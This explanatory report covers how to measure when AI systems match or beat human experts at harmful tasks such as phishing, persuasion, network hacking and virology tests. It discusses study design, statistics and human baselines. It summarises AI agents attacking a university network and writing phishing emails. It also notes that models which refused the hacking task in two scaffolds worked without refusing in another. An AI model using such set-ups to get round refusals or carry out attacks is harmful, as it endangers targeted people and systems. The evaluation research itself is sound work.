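# Measuring When AI Matches or Exceeds Human Experts at Harmful Tasks

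## What it means for AI to overtake experts at a harmful task

In the study of AI risk, a crossover is the point at which an AI system first matches or outperforms a stated group of people at a task. Researchers worry about tasks like writing deceptive emails, changing people's minds and breaking into computer networks, where a shortage of skilled people has prevented some of the harm. In spring 2025 Hoxhunt, a company that trains office workers to spot scams, announced a crossover in phishing, the sending of emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link. According to Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025), its AI agent had become 24% more effective than its "elite" red teams, professionals who attack an organisation to test its defences.

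The figure means little on its own. Hoxhunt counted clicks, so a person who clicked and then closed the page is weighted the same as one who typed in a password. The recipients were all users of Hoxhunt's own platform, so the company had trained everyone it tested, as Osterman Research noted in *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025). Hoxhunt calls its red teams elite but gives neither their number nor their record. Its AI was an agent whose prompts and models the staff kept revising, so the result applies only to one company's tool in one month. SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows* brought the claim to a wider audience and noted that effectiveness meant clicks, but it did not say who received the emails.

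### The five parts of a crossover claim

Anyone who claims that AI has overtaken experts at a harmful task has to state the task, the measure of success, the human comparison group, the AI system and the date.

The task includes its conditions, such as who the targets are and how long each side may work. The measure turns each attempt into a number. The human group might be crowd workers, working professionals or champions, and the claim should state whether the AI has to beat the average member or the best one. The AI system includes the model, its scaffold (the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and sub-agents) and its budget (the computing that testers let it use on each attempt). The dates of both the AI and human results matter, because human results also go out of date. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting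 Research Institute compared the AI forecasters of 2026 with expert humans whose forecasts it had last collected in 2024.

An invented example shows how much each part of the claim matters. A bank wants to know whether AI writes better phishing emails than its five testers. It sends AI-written emails to 1,000 of its staff and the testers' emails to another 1,000, and counts the clicks. The top row of the table gives the result, and each row below it changes only one of the claim's five parts.

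| What the bank changes | AI, per 1,000 emails | Humans, per 1,000 emails | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clicks, all staff, average of the five testers) | 40 | 30 | AI |
| Task: only IT staff receive the emails | 8 | 12 | Humans |
| Measure: passwords typed in, instead of clicks | 10 | 15 | Humans |
| Human group: the best of the five testers | 40 | 45 | Humans |
| AI system: same model, no access to recipients' job titles | 20 | 30 | Humans |
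| Date: the previous year's model | 22 | 30 | Humans |

Every row could come from an honest test, so the bank could announce or deny a crossing by choosing which row to report. The gap of ten clicks in the top row may also be due to luck. With 1,000 recipients on each side, chance alone would produce a gap that size more than one time in five, so such claims need statistical tests.

Real results also vary with how a model is run and how its work is scored. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten security professionals with several AI agents at finding weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. OpenAI's GPT-5 model outscored five of the ten professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers built for the purpose. It outscored two in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold and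 none in a third, CyAgent. The choice of measure mattered too, but less. The strongest version of ARTEMIS, which mixed models from three companies, beat nine of the professionals on the researchers' score, which gives extra credit for difficult and dangerous finds. It beat eight on a plain count of valid weaknesses.

### Four test cases and how researchers score them

The most useful comparisons between AI and skilled humans are in phishing, persuasion, forecasting, hacking, and coding. Forecasting and coding are not harmful in themselves, but they are worth including because their comparisons with humans are well documented and involve the same measurement problems. Persuasion and finding software flaws are dual-use tasks, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

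The usual measure for phishing is the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link. It is simple but depends heavily on circumstances. In March 2025, Hoxhunt's click rates were between 2 and 3% for both AI and humans. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reported 54% for both expert-written and AI-written emails, which were sent to volunteers from around university campuses. Because circumstances affect the rate so much, the difference between the two studies is not a reliable measure of phishing skill, and AI and human click rates should be compared only within the same test.

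To measure persuasion, researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after they talk with a persuader. Because answers can change without any persuasion, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared every persuader with a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Relative to that group, elite competitive debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI's lead disappeared in a later experiment, when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length and matched it against debaters who had received extra coaching. The skill is dual-use, since the same researchers found AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

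Forecasting has the simplest measure, the Brier score, on which lower is better. Each question's score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The Brier score is the average over all questions. If a forecaster gives 80% to an interest-rate cut that happens and 60% to a strike that does not, the rate cut scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, the strike scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, and the average is 0.20. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, puts perfect accuracy at 0 and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything at 0.25, so 0.20 is only a little better than always answering 50%.

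Forecasters also cannot expect to improve their Brier scores by exaggerating or hedging. Someone who believes that an event has probability *q* but announces *p* expects to score *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The human group in these contests usually consists of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts.

Researchers commonly measure hacking ability in two ways. One is to count the weaknesses found in a fixed time, often weighted by seriousness, as in the university network test. The other is to estimate the time horizon, which expresses an AI's ability in human working time. The research non-profit METR applies this method to software work in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then runs the AI on all the tasks and fits a curve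 that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time. The task length at which the curve passes 50% is the 50% time horizon. Some researchers prefer the stricter 80% threshold.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does the same for hacking. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in AISI's set. Newer models perform so much better that the set can barely measure them, but the wording is still worth copying because it names the task, the measure, the human group, the model and the budget in one sentence. The result doesn't show AI overtaking experts, however. Experts in a time-horizon test only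 provide the task times and aren't compared with the model, and no particular number of minutes marks the point where AI overtakes them.

### AI alone, people alone, and people with AI

Most of these comparisons test an AI working alone against a human working alone, but an attacker can combine the two. Heiding and colleagues tested all three arrangements in one experiment. Emails written by human experts drew clicks from 54% of recipients, as did fully automated AI emails. AI emails with a person in the loop drew clicks from 56%, and an ordinary phishing email from 12%. The experiment had only 101 recipients in four groups, so the human-AI team's two-point edge is negligible when a single click moved a group's rate by about four points.

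Measuring how much AI assists people requires a different comparison, between people who have AI and similar people who do not. The difference in their performance is called uplift. For *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), the research organisation RAND gave half of 157 participants access to leading AI models and set everyone the same kinds of hacking challenge. On the easiest challenge, AI access raised the completion rate of novices by 18 percentage points and that of technically trained participants by 5. However, most of the study's estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance, and almost nobody finished the harder challenges with or without AI.

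Both RAND's study and the university network test used GPT-5. In the network test, GPT-5 working alone in a good scaffold outscored half of a group of professionals, but in RAND's study, access to GPT-5 and rival models helped participants little, as far as the researchers could detect. The tasks and the people differed, and half of RAND's participants with AI ran into refusals, while Lin and colleagues saw none in their ARTEMIS runs. The results therefore do not contradict each other, but they show that it is risky to infer uplift from autonomous performance, or the reverse.

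Hoxhunt had its agent write new phishing emails and improve ones that humans had written. The second task is closer to human-AI teamwork than to AI working alone. The company's published click rates do not separate the two tasks, so its claim does not fit clearly into either category.

### Who acts on these claims

AI developers use capability results to decide when a model needs stronger protection. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI holds back a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI rated a model Critical for cybersecurity for the first time. Its reason was that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding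 each step. That criterion concerns autonomy and doesn't require the model to outperform any particular group of people. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses both kinds of comparison. Its hacking threshold depends on uplift, or how much a model adds to the harm that attackers can do. One of its thresholds for AI research is effectively a crossover, reached when the AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. In chemistry and biology, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, treats expert performance as the most informative comparison in many cases. It also requires developers to state the experts' areas of expertise and their education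 or experience, since outsiders otherwise cannot tell what "expert" means.

Governments use the results to plan and to warn. AISI tracks hacking time horizons so that the government can prepare, and works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises businesses. On 1 December 2026, after two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking exercise, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told organisations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC advised them to expose less to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. The solved exercise prompted this warning, although no one had announced that AI had beaten human experts. The NCSC also plans from forecasts, and its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* projects the threat to 2028.

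Defenders, the people who protect companies and their staff, have to decide whether crossover claims justify spending on faster repairs, more testing or different training. Some of these claims come from firms with something to sell. Hoxhunt concluded from its result that companies should replace conventional awareness courses with adaptive phishing training, which it sells. The result may still be right, but Hoxhunt's commercial interest is a good reason to ask for all five parts.

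People disagree about how much weight to give claims that AI has overtaken experts at a harmful task. Some think a well-designed contest between AI and capable, motivated experts can show when this happens. Others respond that the result depends on which experts the organisers choose, so the same AI system can beat one group and lose to another in the same month. Still others think that matching experts is the wrong threshold, because cheap AI that runs without rest can do serious harm below expert level, and a win in a test may change little outside it.

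## The view that a well-designed contest can find the crossing

The case for direct contests starts from the fact that a better test would have avoided most of the faults in Hoxhunt's claim. On this view, whether AI has overtaken experts is an ordinary empirical question, like whether a new drug works as well as an old one, and researchers can answer it with methods that medicine already uses.

In a good contest, the organisers give AI and humans the same task under the same conditions. They assign the targets at random, so that neither side gets the more gullible ones. They preregister the study, publishing the measure, the human group and the planned analysis before collecting any data. They pay the experts enough to make them try, and whoever scores the results doesn't know which side produced them. If AI still wins, it is either better at the task or lucky, and a statistical test can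 estimate how often luck alone would produce a lead that large.

The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues come closest to this ideal. Software randomly assigned each participant to a human or an AI, and the researchers did not tell participants which. The team preregistered all four experiments and paid the debaters £30 an hour to prepare, plus bonuses that grew with their success relative to AI. Lin and colleagues gave AI agents and professionals the same network and virtual machine, and counted only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's 16-hour runs because the professionals had ten. The Forecasting Research Institute can score impartially because forecasters submit their predictions before anyone knows the answer and a formula scores them.

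Preregistration matters more than it may seem to, because it would have made the bank in the earlier example choose a row of its table before seeing the clicks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that give some people access to AI and withhold it from others. It adds a precaution that drug trials don't need, which is to fix the exact model version, because a developer can update a model halfway through a study.

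### Win, tie or no answer

Let *D* be AI's performance minus human performance, so a positive *D* means AI did better. Let the margin *m*, fixed in advance, be the smallest difference that matters. A contest produces an estimate of *D* with a confidence interval (CI) around it, and the conclusion depends on where the whole interval lies. The intervals below are invented, with *m* set at 5 percentage points.

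| 95% CI for *D* | Position | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| +1 to +9 | Wholly above 0 | Superiority: AI is better |
| −3 to +7 | Wholly above −*m* | Non-inferiority: AI is at most slightly worse |
| −3 to +3 | Wholly between −*m* and *m* | Parity: any difference is too small to matter |
| −9 to +6 | None of these | Inconclusive |
| −12 to −6 | Wholly below −*m* | Humans are better by more than the margin |

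A single confidence interval can show both that AI is superior to human experts and that the two are at parity. An interval from +1 to +4, for example, would put AI ahead, but by little enough to count as parity.

The rules come from drug trials. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) defines all three positive results by the position of the 95% CI, and uses "equivalence" for what this report calls parity. The US Food and Drug Administration has its own guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016).

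Statisticians disagree about how wide the confidence interval (CI) should be. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the usual parity test as two one-sided tests, one to rule out that AI is worse by more than *m* and one to rule out that it is better by more than *m*. Running each test at the 5% level is equivalent to checking whether a 90% CI fits inside the margins. The EMA asks for a 95% CI, which cuts the risk of a false pass from 5% to 2.5%.

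That choice can decide a result. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared nine AI models with skilled analysts at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The models and analysts worked on the same two small programs and could score up to seven points on each. The researchers set *m* at one point because even strong analysts sometimes miss an item. On one program, a group of three leading models averaged 0.43 points less than the top ten humans. The test for non-inferiority gave a p-value of 0.029, meaning that if the models were really a full point behind, a result at least this good would turn up about 3% of the time. The group therefore passed at the 5% level but would have failed at EMA's 2.5%. On the other program, it trailed by 1.5 points and failed at both levels.

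GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 each passed on both programs when tested individually. This is good evidence about those two programs but thin evidence about reverse engineering in general. Each model made five attempts at each program, so the intervals reflect how much a model's results vary between attempts but not between programs, which is probably the larger source of uncertainty.

The margin also needs a justification. According to *Superiority and non-inferiority*, it should be the smallest difference that matters in practice, whichever test the researchers run. EMA warns against choosing a margin to fit the sample a team can recruit. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, reports that a common upper limit for *m* is half the lower end of the 95% CI for the established treatment's benefit over a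 control group. The coached debaters in the persuasion experiments moved opinions by 9.7 points more than the control conversation, with a CI from 7.7 to 11.8. Half of 7.7 caps the margin at just under 4 points.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a tie

Suppose AI and humans each make 25 attempts and each succeed 12 times. The estimated difference is zero, and it will not be significant on any standard test. But the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.48 × 0.52 / 25), or about 14 percentage points, and the 95% CI extends 1.96 standard errors each way. AI could be anywhere from 28 points worse than the humans to 28 points better, a range too wide to show whether it has matched them.

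Treating such a result as a tie also rewards bad research, because smaller studies are more likely to find no significant difference. If humans succeed half the time and AI only 30% of the time, a contest with 25 attempts on each side will find no significant difference about seven times in ten. Axelsson notes that medical researchers often present inconclusive trials as evidence that a new treatment is as good as the old one.

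The Forecasting Research Institute comes close to the same mistake. It describes several AI systems as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters and as having "likely" reached parity, citing p-values of 0.41, 0.16, 0.15 and 0.14 from tests for a difference. Those p-values mean only that the institute didn't detect a gap. To support parity, it would have to state how large a gap in Brier score matters and show that the confidence interval excludes a gap that large. Parity may well be the right guess, and the institute does hedge, but the p-values don't establish it.

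The persuasion experiments have a better candidate for a tie. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a difference of 0.0 points between the slowed-down AI and the coached debaters, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6. That interval fits easily inside the margin of nearly 4 points worked out above, and it would also fit inside a margin of 2, though not of 1. However, these margins were chosen after the result was known, when they should have been set beforehand.

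A badly run contest can also produce a false tie. If participants don't read the messages, or the scoring is close to random, AI and humans will get similar results even if their skills differ greatly. The EMA notes that this risk applies only to claims of similarity, since sloppiness doesn't make a false finding of superiority more likely. Its preferred safeguard is a third group that gets a placebo. In the persuasion experiments, the control conversation served as the placebo. The coached debaters clearly beat it, so their tie with slowed-down AI can't be explained by a test on which nobody could do well.

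### How many attempts a contest needs

*Practical approaches to Bayesian sample size determination in non-inferiority trials* gives the standard formula for outcomes that are either success or failure. When AI and humans both have a true success rate *p*, the number of attempts needed on each side is

*n* = (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

Here *z*<sub>α</sub> depends on the risk of a false pass that the researchers will accept, and *z*<sub>β</sub> on how sure they want to be of passing if the two sides are equal. For a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of passing, the values are 1.645 and 0.84. With *p* at 50% and *m* at 5 points, *n* = 2.486² × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,240 attempts on each side. The EMA's stricter rule raises *z*<sub>α</sub> to 1.96 and *n* to about 1,570. Halving the margin quadruples the number of attempts needed under either rule.

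A contest needs roughly as many attempts to detect a true AI lead of 5 points as to rule out an AI deficit of 5 points because, as *Superiority and non-inferiority* explains, the two calculations mirror each other.

Samples that large are feasible for phishing emails and online conversations, but not for ten-hour break-ins by paid professionals. Lin and colleagues say their samples were too small for adequately powered hypothesis tests. Their ranking describes how ten people and a few AI runs performed on one network, so it can't show that AI matches or exceeds professionals in general.

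Counting attempts can also overstate how much evidence a study has. If five testers write all the human emails, the emails resemble one another, because each tester has a style and a level of skill. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* corrects for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where *n* is now the number of attempts per tester and ρ is the correlation between attempts by the same tester. Even if ρ is only 0.01, five testers can never supply more information than 500 independent emails, however many they send. A bank that wanted to compare AI with testers in general, not just its own five, would need at least 13 testers to match 1,240 independent emails.

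Pairing, by contrast, reduces the number of attempts needed. When AI and humans attempt the same tasks, researchers can take the difference on each task, which cancels out the task's difficulty. If AI and human results have a correlation of 0.6, about 500 shared tasks give the same precision as 1,240 separate attempts on each side. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends confidence intervals on paired differences for this reason. The software package it describes, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations, so the five attempts per model in Doria and colleagues would be too few.

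### How luck makes crossings appear early

Testers often compare many AI systems with one human score. Suppose 20 systems are all exactly as good as the humans, and each makes 200 attempts with a 50% chance of success. The highest scorer will on average land 6 to 7 percentage points above its true success rate, or about 1.9 standard errors. If the testers know the human score exactly and allow each system a 2.5% chance of a false win, the chance of at least one false win is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

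The human score also depends partly on luck. If the humans did unusually badly, many systems will beat them at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's preliminary leaderboard ranked 17 submissions above superforecasters, but all 17 were compared with the same human benchmark, so they are not 17 separate confirmations.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 20 systems, each gets 0.125% instead of 2.5%, and has to lead by about 3 standard errors instead of 2. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It ranks the *N* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/*N*, and counts the first *k* results as findings. This keeps the expected share of findings that are false at or below 5%, which suits a survey of many models. It is less suitable for a claim that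 AI has crossed for the first time, because one false finding is enough to get the date wrong. The best check on that claim is to retest the winning system on fresh tasks.

Doria and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg for their 18 comparisons of models with humans, and again for 90 tests of whether models improved when they received the program code in a different form. Fifteen of the 90 passed. The correction was sound, but five attempts in each condition gave it very little data. The smallest p-value such a test can produce with that many attempts is 2/252, or 0.008, and all fifteen results were at that minimum. If one had been higher, the threshold for the other fourteen would have fallen below that minimum and none would have passed.

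The same arithmetic applies to claims that some humans still beat AI. Of 318 estimates for individual persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found three that were above AI's average at the 5% level. If every persuader had been exactly as good as AI, chance alone would have produced about 16 such estimates.

Repeated testing has a similar effect. An AI might trail humans by 10 points in January and gain one point a month, drawing level in November. If testers run 200 fresh attempts on each side every month, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 5 points. If they announce a crossing the first time the AI's score is higher, they will more likely than not have announced it by July, and there is an 87% chance that they will do so before November.

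If the testers wait until the whole 95% confidence interval for AI's lead is above zero, the chance of a premature announcement falls below 4%. But the announcement will then typically come the following May, six months late, because a test of this size can detect only a sizable lead. No threshold eliminates both early and late announcements. The testers can reduce both errors by running larger contests, or they can report a range, from the last test that humans clearly won to the first that AI clearly won.

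Researchers also test repeatedly when they check one contest's results as they come in and stop as soon as AI is significantly ahead. Five evenly spaced looks raise the risk of a false win from 2.5% to about 7%. Researchers can prevent this increase by fixing the number of looks in advance and dividing the permitted error among them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for any new causal claim.

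A slower error builds up when testers stop comparing each new AI with human experts. Once an AI has come within 5 points of the experts, testers may be tempted to use it as the standard for the next AI, because that is cheaper than hiring experts again. If the next AI comes within 5 points of the first, it may be 10 points below the experts. Axelsson describes this drift in medicine, where critics call it "biocreep".

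### How weak elicitation makes crossings appear late

A contest measures what an AI does in one set-up, and a poor set-up hides ability. In the main test by Doria and colleagues, models had to request pieces of a program through an analysis tool. Gemma 4, a small model that anyone can download, averaged 3.2 points out of 7 on one of the programs, compared with 6.7 for the top humans. The researchers then gave the same model the whole program at once, already translated into readable code. Its average rose to 6.8, about level with the top humans, and to 7.0 with a different translation tool.

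No model made a comparable jump to the human level on the other program, and GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K3 did worse there with one of the alternative inputs. Testers therefore can't rely on one set-up for every model. The leading models ran without their extended reasoning modes, so their scores may also be too low.

Refusals are an extreme case. Lin and colleagues report that two ready-made scaffolds found no weaknesses in the network test because the models inside them refused the task, while the same models worked without refusing inside ARTEMIS. Someone who tested only those two scaffolds might have concluded that AI was far below professional level.

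Testers should remedy this by trying many prompts, tools and budgets on practice tasks, then keeping the best set-up unchanged for the contest. If they choose the set-up on the contest tasks themselves, they bring back the luckiest-of-20 problem, because the set-up with the best score may just have been lucky. Hackenburg and colleagues did something close to choosing a set-up in advance when they gave their AI persuaders a strategy that earlier research had found most effective.

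Even then, nobody can prove that a better set-up doesn't exist, so if AI loses, the crossing may still have happened in a set-up that nobody tried. But if AI wins a sound contest, the crossing has happened by that date, for that task and that group of people. A contest can therefore give a latest date for a crossing with some confidence, but hardly ever an earliest one.

Humans can underperform for similar reasons, which makes the crossing appear too early. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that a poorly motivated or badly equipped human group sets the bar too low and exaggerates the risk from AI. It requires developers to report how much time participants had and what resources they could use. The persuasion team tested whether its debaters could do better. About eight hours of coaching against the AI that had beaten them improved their results by 1.0 point (CI −0.5 to +2.5). The coaching may have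 had no effect, and even a 2.5-point gain would be well short of the 4.1 points by which AI at full speed still led them.

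## The view that the answer depends on which humans are chosen

Even a well-run contest shows only when AI passed the people who took part. Critics of claims that AI has overtaken human experts think that the choice of participants often decides the result. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) contains an example. Several models took a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. All of them beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. OpenAI could have announced that AI had passed the experts or that it hadn't, depending on which score it used as the baseline.

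On this view, human ability varies so widely that AI can take years to get from the bottom of the range to the top. Testers will therefore find that AI overtakes humans earlier if they recruit people near the bottom than if they recruit near the top. Honest testers can reach different results this way, because every choice of people has some merit.

### The choices behind a human score

Human scores differ most depending on who takes the test. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects, crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) scored 34.5%, while the test's creators estimated that experts would score 89.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, specialists scored between 70% and 81% in their own fields, and skilled people from other fields scored 22%. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*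 collects these figures to try to put people and AI on one scale.

Some human baselines are set without testing anyone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares AI with humans on several benchmarks. For office work and household robotics, it sets the human score at 100% because people routinely do such tasks, so AI has to be flawless to match them. For medical diagnosis, its human baseline comes from general doctors who had no access to a search engine, so AI only has to outperform non-specialists working under a handicap.

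Two samples from the same population can also score differently. The GPQA specialists whom OpenAI recruited scored 69.7%, and another group of specialists scored 81.2%. When it announced a newer science benchmark, OpenAI used 70% as the expert baseline and reported that GPT-5.2 had scored 92%. That model outscored both groups, but a model that scored 75% would have beaten only the first.

An AI is more likely to outscore every expert when there are few of them. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and placed it in the "100th percentile" on a virology test, meaning it outscored every expert who had taken the test. How impressive that is depends on the number of experts. An AI at the 90th percentile of all experts has a 35% chance of outscoring ten experts chosen at random. SecureBio's experts also often answered only some of the questions.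 On another of its tests, the only expert who did as well as the model had answered just two questions.

Pay and practice affect how much of their ability people show. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing research experiments, paid each of 24 experienced researchers to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before the task. Without this preparation, low scores could have reflected rusty knowledge as well as poor judgement. Familiarity with the material can matter as much as general skill. In METR's software tests, for example, contractors who are new to a code base need far longer than its maintainers.

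Time limits are hard to match because people and AI work at different speeds. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares an AI with contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. The contestants had five hours for three problems, while the AI gave a single response per run. It is impressive if the AI wins on those terms, but it may lose only because it had no chance to revise its work.

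The tools people use now include AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build and improve AI agents for businesses, had two people attempt each task and let them use an AI coding assistant. Its AI agent scored below the stronger of the two on most tasks. *TasteVal* gave its researchers the same AI programmer that the AI system used, but banned AI help with designing experiments and interpreting the results. This rule is more informative about whether AI has better judgement than people, because both sides get the same programming help and the researchers must rely on their own judgement. The *AppSci-Bench* rule is better for predicting whether AI will outperform professionals in practice, since most of them can now use AI.

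People can also work in teams. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest in which eight teams of mathematicians and strong students had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 very hard problems. OpenAI's o4-mini model solved 22% of them and beat the average team. But the teams combined did better than o4-mini, solving 35% according to General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, if we count every problem that at least one team solved. This combined score favors humans, though, because it gives them eight attempts at each problem, and AI should have had eight too.

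### Averages, crowds and champions

After people finish the test, the testers still have to turn many scores into one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) does this in three different ways across four biology tests.

| Test | Human summary | Score to beat | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Median expert | 22.1% | Above |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory procedures) | Expert consensus | 54% | Below |
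| Tacit knowledge | Expert consensus | 80% | Just above if refusals count as correct, otherwise below |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of 12 experts | 36.4% | Below |

The model's only clear win was against the median expert. The tests differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the way expert scores were summarized decided the outcome. Still, it is hard to tell from the table whether the model is better than an expert at laboratory troubleshooting.

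The labels aren't always reliable either. The system card calls 54% on ProtocolQA the consensus score, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), also from OpenAI, calls it the score of an 80th-percentile expert. That paper defines consensus, on the tacit knowledge test, as the answer that experts chose most often. Test-takers answer ProtocolQA in their own words, which makes a most common answer hard to identify, so the percentile is probably the right label.

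A consensus can be far more accurate than its members. If 15 experts each answer 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote will be right 79% of the time. This is presumably why the consensus scored 17 points higher than the 80th-percentile expert on OpenAI's tacit knowledge test.

But even a large crowd of experts can be a weak baseline if its members share the same mistaken beliefs. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 specialists predicted which of two versions of a web page had done better with real users. Individually they were right 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing, and their majority vote was right on 24 of 50 pages. They agreed with each other far more than with the results. Their answers had a correlation of 0.54, so the correction for several emails by one tester gives 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54), or about 1.8 independent opinions.

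### How the baseline moves the date

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose that a human population's scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that AI gains 10 points a year. The number of years between AI passing the mean and passing another baseline is then the difference between the two scores divided by 10.

| Human baseline | Score | When AI passes it |
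|---|---|---|
| Average of a less skilled group | 30 | 2.0 years before the mean |
| Mean of the population | 50 | – |
| 80th percentile | 58.4 | 0.8 years after the mean |
| Expected best of 5 people | 61.6 | 1.2 years after |
| 90th percentile | 62.8 | 1.3 years after |
| Expected best of 100 people | 75.1 | 2.5 years after |

The dates span four and a half years, although the AI is the same in every row. "The best human" is a particularly unstable baseline because it rises with the number of people tested. Using the best of 1,000 people instead of the best of 100 would delay the crossing by another nine months.

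Small samples leave the crossing date uncertain even when everyone agrees on the population and the summary statistic. With five people from this population, the mean score has a 95% confidence interval of about 9 points either way, so the crossing could fall anywhere in a 21-month period. Narrowing the date to within two months either way would take about 140 people.

The critics' case is weaker where AI improves quickly compared with the spread of human ability. If AI gained 40 points a year instead of 10, the delay between matching the mean and matching the best of 100 would shrink from two and a half years to seven and a half months.

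So far the humans have stood still. If AI trails them by *G* points, gains *a* points a year, and the humans gain *h*, the time to crossing is

*T* = *G* / (*a* − *h*)

An AI that trails humans by 20 points and gains 10 points a year catches up in 2 years if the humans don't improve, 2.5 years if they gain 2 points a year, and 4 years if they gain 5. It never catches up if they gain 10 or more points a year.

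A frozen baseline is a human score that testers measure once and keep reusing, so it leaves out *h*. In the case where humans gain 2 points a year, testers with a frozen baseline would announce a crossing after 2 years, when AI was still 4 points behind the humans of that time. The Forecasting Research Institute's comparison uses superforecaster scores from 2024 as a frozen baseline. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has objected to the comparison.

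If people can consult the latest model, the two rates can become linked, because their scores will tend to rise whenever the model improves. AI working alone may then never get clearly ahead of them. If people who work without AI lose skill because they normally rely on it, *h* becomes negative and the crossing comes sooner, even though AI has not improved any faster.

### How often anyone measures humans at all

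Many AI tests have no human score. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 leading-conference papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They counted 146 with a human baseline and 305 without. These counts add up to six more than the number of papers, but the share with a baseline is about a third using either total. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies published on their own, so it doesn't show how often AI developers use baselines today.

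Without a human baseline, readers can miss that a model has matched or exceeded experts. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores only with those of other Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added expert scores from other publications and found that the model outperformed the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

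Those added scores weren't fully comparable. On the virology test, the experts had to pick out every correct answer to a question, while Gemini only had to find one. This difference matters, since OpenAI's o3 model scored 59% on an easier version of the test and 44% on the harder one. Reed and colleagues disclose the mismatch, so readers can discount the comparison.

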